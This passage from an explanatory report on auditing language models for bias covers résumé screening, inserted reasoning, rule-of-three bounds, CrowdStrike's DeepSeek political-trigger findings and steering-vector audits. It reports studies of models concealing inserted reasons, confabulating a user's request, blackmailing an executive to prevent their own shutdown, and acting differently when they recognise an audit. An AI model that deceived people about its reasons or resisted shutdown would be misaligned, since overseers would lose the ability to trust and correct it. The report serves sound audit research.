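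### Names and sentences in résumé screening

Macar and colleagues also studied a cue closer to those in most audits, the name on a résumé. They used eight of Karvonen and Marks's prompts for an information technology job, all chosen because the decisions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B varied from run to run. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model produced 500 reasoning texts for each combination of résumé and name.

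The researchers grouped similar sentences and restarted the model from each point in its written reasoning to find out which sentences affected its decisions. The effect of a sentence is the change in the rate of interview offers after the model writes it. For all eight résumés, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points, and the model wrote that sentence more often for the Black woman than for the White man.

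These effects are hard to guess by reading the reasoning. Comments that a candidate was too senior usually lowered the rate, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised it for four résumés, perhaps because the model tended to argue against the suggestion in its next sentence.

The researchers then estimated how much of the name's effect these sentences could explain. For each résumé, they ran a regression that predicted the decision from the name and from 16 yes-or-no variables, each recording whether a certain kind of sentence appeared. In the comparison between a Black woman and a White man, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap across the eight résumés. At that share, a 10-point gap in interview rates would shrink to 2.25 points among texts that contain the same kinds of sentence. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

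The figure suggests that much of the name's influence was visible in the reasoning as a change in which arguments the model chose, but the estimate is imprecise because it averages percentages. A résumé with a tiny gap counts as much as one with a large gap, even though the share explained is almost arbitrary when the gap is tiny.

The regression also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the sentences and the decision. This assumption is in one respect safer for a language model than for a person, because a model's answer depends only on the prompt, the text so far and the random draws. But the regression's 16 variables leave out most of the text. If an early remark about managing 140 people leads the model both to call the candidate too senior and to refuse the interview, the regression may wrongly attribute the refusal to the sentence calling the candidate too senior.

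Sentences that only announce the verdict cause a similar problem. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a refusal but has a minuscule effect of its own. If such a sentence were among the 16 variables, it would appear to explain the gap regardless of how the name had affected the verdict.

A swap avoids these difficulties because the auditor decides which text goes with which prompt. If the auditor can read the reasoning but not replace it, the simplest alternative is to compare how often each kind of sentence appears under each name. This comparison tests whether the name changes the reasoning, but not whether that change affects the decision.

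### Inserting a reason and asking about it

Hao and colleagues tested the other half of the indirect route, from the reasoning to the answer, by writing part of the reasoning themselves. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of 50 lists, they identified an item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They then began the model's reasoning with a decision to leave that item out and let the model continue.

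Some inserted reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were extreme, for example that the model hated humans and Einstein was human. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. They counted an explanation as disclosure only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
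|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed normally | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item listed after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The first three rows show that text in the reasoning can change the answer. When the models did not disclose the inserted reason, they gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment.

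The disclosure rates need some correction. The paper says in one place that the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the model had omitted the item, but elsewhere that they asked it after all 30,000 responses. If they asked it every time, many of the questions to DeepSeek-R1 were about an item it had listed, and its disclosure rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% among actual omissions. The correction makes little difference for extreme reasons, where the average across the three models stays below 10%. A tendency to avoid repeating hateful language could explain some of the difference between plausible and extreme reasons.

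A commercial model that is later asked for its reasons may no longer have access to the reasoning it wrote. In the ordinary conversation that OpenAI's guide describes, the service discards the reasoning after each turn. A wrong explanation would therefore not be evidence of concealment. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning was evidently still available in at least some cases, because one of the disclosures describes its contents.

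Reasoning can also carry an influence while misdescribing it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked a small model for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the concept of an antibiotic in the model. In its reasoning, the model falsely claimed that the user had changed the request to antibiotics, and it then wrote a haiku about antibiotics. A large indirect effect therefore shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, though that reasoning may still be false.

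### Unnatural text and small models

Each of these interventions can produce a combination that would not occur in normal use. Reasoning that refers to a professor makes no sense in a prompt without one, and the model may detect the mismatch. Using only silent texts avoids the most obvious contradictions but limits the conclusions to those texts. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's main comparison, only 2% to 19% of the texts were silent, depending on the model and cue.

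Macar and colleagues measured how much it matters if text inserted into a model's reasoning is unnatural. They used a scenario where the model can prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an executive, and inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from other models or other runs, had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model had generated at that same point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The model ignored about a quarter of the sentences from other sources, but only 11% of those it had generated at that point.

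An experiment with unnatural text can therefore underestimate the influence of reasoning, though not always. On mathematics problems the pattern was reversed, and the model ignored 32% of its own sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. Hao and colleagues' extreme reasons were also highly unnatural, and the models usually followed them. But those reasons were explicit instructions, so the result may be weak evidence about the subtler shifts that a name or a sentence about religion would produce.

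Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, both transplant studies used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the résumé study used one with 8 billion. These results may not carry over to larger models, since Qwen-3-32B behaved differently from the smaller ones. Linzmayer and Elhadad included GPT-5.4 in their other tests but could not run transplants on it because OpenAI does not expose its reasoning. Only the developers of the leading commercial models, or auditors working with their cooperation, can currently measure whether a cue acts through those models' reasoning.

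## What a clean result does not rule out

Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 pairs of loan files, with and without the sentence about religion, and the decision never changes. The true flip rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the probability of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

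If none of 3,000 prompt pairs flips, the auditor can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to put an upper limit on the likely rate of side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

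A rate of 0.1% may still matter, because for a lender that decides a million applications a year, it would mean up to 1,000 decisions that depend on the sentence. But the bound also covers effects that cancel out, because the average size of a cue's effect, ignoring direction, cannot exceed the flip rate.

Few audits will find no flips at all, since even a noise floor of 2.5% would produce about 75 flips in 3,000 pairs. A clean result therefore usually means the audit found no significant gap, and a bound on the gap has to come from an equivalence test.

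A clean result is also weak evidence about rare effects. By the method in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a clean run of 520 trials is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. It therefore barely helps to distinguish the two lower rates.

### What the bound covers

The bound assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 3,000 pairs came from 60 templates, and the sentence mattered only in some templates, the bound would be 3/60, or 5% of templates. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 100 of the pairs came from self-employed applicants, the flip rate among them could be as high as 3%.

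The result applies only to the wording, inputs, deployment and outcome that the auditor tested, and each of these can matter:

- **Wording.** In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), most single-token changes to a coding prompt had no effect on whether the code worked and was secure. At a few positions, nearly all of the 18 changes tried altered the result.
- **Inputs.** *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looked at rare failures on problems generated from templates. The failures fell roughly evenly across names, drinks and locations, but clustered at a few values of certain numbers.
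- **Deployment.** DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed from those of other models in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference.
- **Outcome.** Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described the user to two coding models in 18 ways that varied nationality, gender and experience. They found no systematic pattern in security flaws, but the descriptions lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised it by 3.4 to 5.7 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

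A clean result also provides no evidence about cues that nobody proposed, and a model that recognises an audit may behave differently outside it.

### Rare combinations

Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible combinations of answers. An audit of 3,000 files can cover less than 0.3% of those combinations.

Suppose the sentence about religion changes the decision only for applicants who are self-employed, moved recently and have no savings account. If each trait independently applies to 5% of applicants, one applicant in 8,000 has all three. A random sample of 3,000 files has a 69% chance of containing no such applicant. The overall flip rate would be far below 0.1%, although religion would decide the outcome for every applicant with all three traits.

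An auditor who writes the files can make rare features common. If each feature is present in half the files at random, a given combination of three features appears in about 375 of the 3,000 files. But a given combination of ten appears in only about three files, and many random combinations would describe implausible applicants. The method also works only for features the auditor has listed.

Detecting a combined effect also takes more data. With a discordant share of 6%, detecting a 2-point difference between the gap for self-employed applicants and the gap for everyone else requires about 4,700 pairs, even if half the files belong to each group. That is four times as many as detecting a 2-point gap overall. Checking all 19 other features this way, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the number to about 8,900.

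Some combinations of prompt features deserve priority. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's bias against people in several marginalised groups could exceed the sum of its biases against each group. Separate audits of race and gender could miss most of such an effect.

### Political words in a coding prompt

Few auditors would think to check whether the word "Tibet" affects the security of computer code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports such a check on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It used 121 descriptions and ran each prompt five times, which produced 30,250 responses. A language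 model then rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of responses from DeepSeek's model contained vulnerable code when the prompt included no description, compared with 27.2% when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. It reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to do this on purpose, and suggests that training on politically acceptable answers may have taught it negative associations with these words.

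The 8-point gap is less certain than one might expect from 30,250 responses, because each description had only 250. With that many responses, chance alone would give each description's rate a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If no description had any effect, the highest of the 120 rates would still typically be about 25%. The Tibet result, which appears to be the largest, is only slightly above that. This calculation may overstate the role of chance because every description used the same 50 tasks, but CrowdStrike does not publish p-values or mention a correction for multiple tests.

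The same data seem to allow a better analysis. The published lists fit a design in which each political phrase appeared in 12 contexts, which would give 3,000 responses per phrase. Pooling those responses would also help separate the effects of the two parts of the cue. The published comparison sets a prompt that mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet against one that mentions neither, so some of the gap could come from the control system.

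DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, it planned a full solution in its reasoning and then declined in its answer. Scoring only usable answers would miss these refusals, as it would Claude 3 Opus's refusals in the mortgage audit.

The forum user gersonkroiz tried to replicate CrowdStrike's result in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* and found no noticeable difference between two of the trigger phrases and a control. The main test collected 100 responses per phrase (20 tasks with five runs each), enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more. In one experiment, the grader rated 85% of the code as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. A further test on 282 samples from a public benchmark also found no difference, but it could easily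 have missed a gap of 8 points. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the replication may have failed because of its method, partly because CrowdStrike left out many details of its own.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether describing an industry, such as nuclear power or health care, changed the security of code from several models. Security scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from prompts with an industry, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). But for any one industry, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The scanners also flagged no code for six of the nine basic tasks, yet the researchers found vulnerabilities in 24 of the 90 programs they read from those six. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for only 43% of prompts, and none of the prompts contained political words. The study therefore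 does not contradict CrowdStrike's result, which still needs a replication with enough responses to detect an 8-point gap.

### Testing from the inside

With access to a model's activations, an auditor can try to change what the model represents about an applicant without choosing any particular words. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this for gender and race. For gender, the method has four steps:

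1. Give the model texts that suggest a man or a woman to varying degrees, and record its activations.
2. Calculate the direction in which the activations differ between the two. This is the steering vector.
3. Take a loan file that does not state the applicant's gender. While the model processes it, remove any existing signal along that direction, then add the vector multiplied by a number between −1 (masculine) and 1 (feminine).
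4. Repeat this for a range of numbers and fit a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

Cyberey and colleagues compared this with ordinary input tests on four simulated tasks: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. For credit scoring, they used 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset and measured the probability that the model called the applicant a bad risk. In the table, negative numbers mean that it did so less often for women:

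| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Steering, vector from other texts | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would have found a gap of less than a point for Llama 3.1, while steering gave a slope of about 5. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the two methods gave opposite results for which gender the model favoured. They gave similar results for Qwen2.5. On admissions and the medical questions, both methods showed little sensitivity in most models, so steering does not always produce a large effect.

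The numbers for steering and input tests are on slightly different scales. The slope is the change per unit of steering, and the full range from masculine to feminine is two units. The result also depends on how the researchers scale the vector. Earlier studies cited in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that a fixed steering strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

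### Whether real prompts would have the same effect

One objection to testing a model by editing its activations is that the model might respond to an internal change that no real loan application would cause.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a strong version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the internal states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the model's internal state to another point in that space, and the probability that some prompt would produce exactly that state is zero.

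However, the theorem concerns exact matches, not how close a prompt could come. Two different prompts also almost never produce exactly the same internal state, yet a model often makes the same decision for both. An audit is concerned with whether some realistic prompt would shift the decision in a similar way.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common ways of editing activations often push models into states outside their normal range. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network. Others can activate pathways that normal inputs don't, and the experiment is then misleading about how the model usually works.

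Cyberey and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their results are not misleading. First, steering for gender hardly changed how much the credit decisions depended on other factors, such as credit history. Second, and more importantly, they replaced the stated gender in the credit files with names. With names given almost exclusively to one sex, the gap for Llama 3.1 was 4.26 points, close to the steering result. For Fin-Llama3, the gap had the same direction with names as with steering. But when they included all names that were at least 90% male or female, which would cover most real applicants, the gap for Llama 3.1 fell to 1.26 points. Steering may therefore show how the model treats extreme cases better than how it treats typical ones.

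The trial task gives the method less support. Each model read a statement by a defendant and decided whether to convict. These are the differences in conviction rates, with positive numbers meaning more convictions for Black defendants:

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering | Steering, vector from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
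| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

For Saul-7B, a legal model, steering gave a slope of 19.66 where the dialect test found a gap of 2.91 points, but the slope fell to 4.62 with a steering vector derived from other texts. Stating the defendant's race had a large effect on all four models, in the opposite direction to steering. The models had seemed to have little bias only because the first input test used dialect. The two input tests gave conflicting results, and for three of the four models neither confirmed the direction of the steering effect.

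A large steering effect is a good reason to test more cues, but it does not show that real applicants get different decisions. To show that, the auditor has to find realistic prompts that produce the difference, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names. An outside auditor cannot steer a closed model, but can still try several cues for the same trait, including strong ones.
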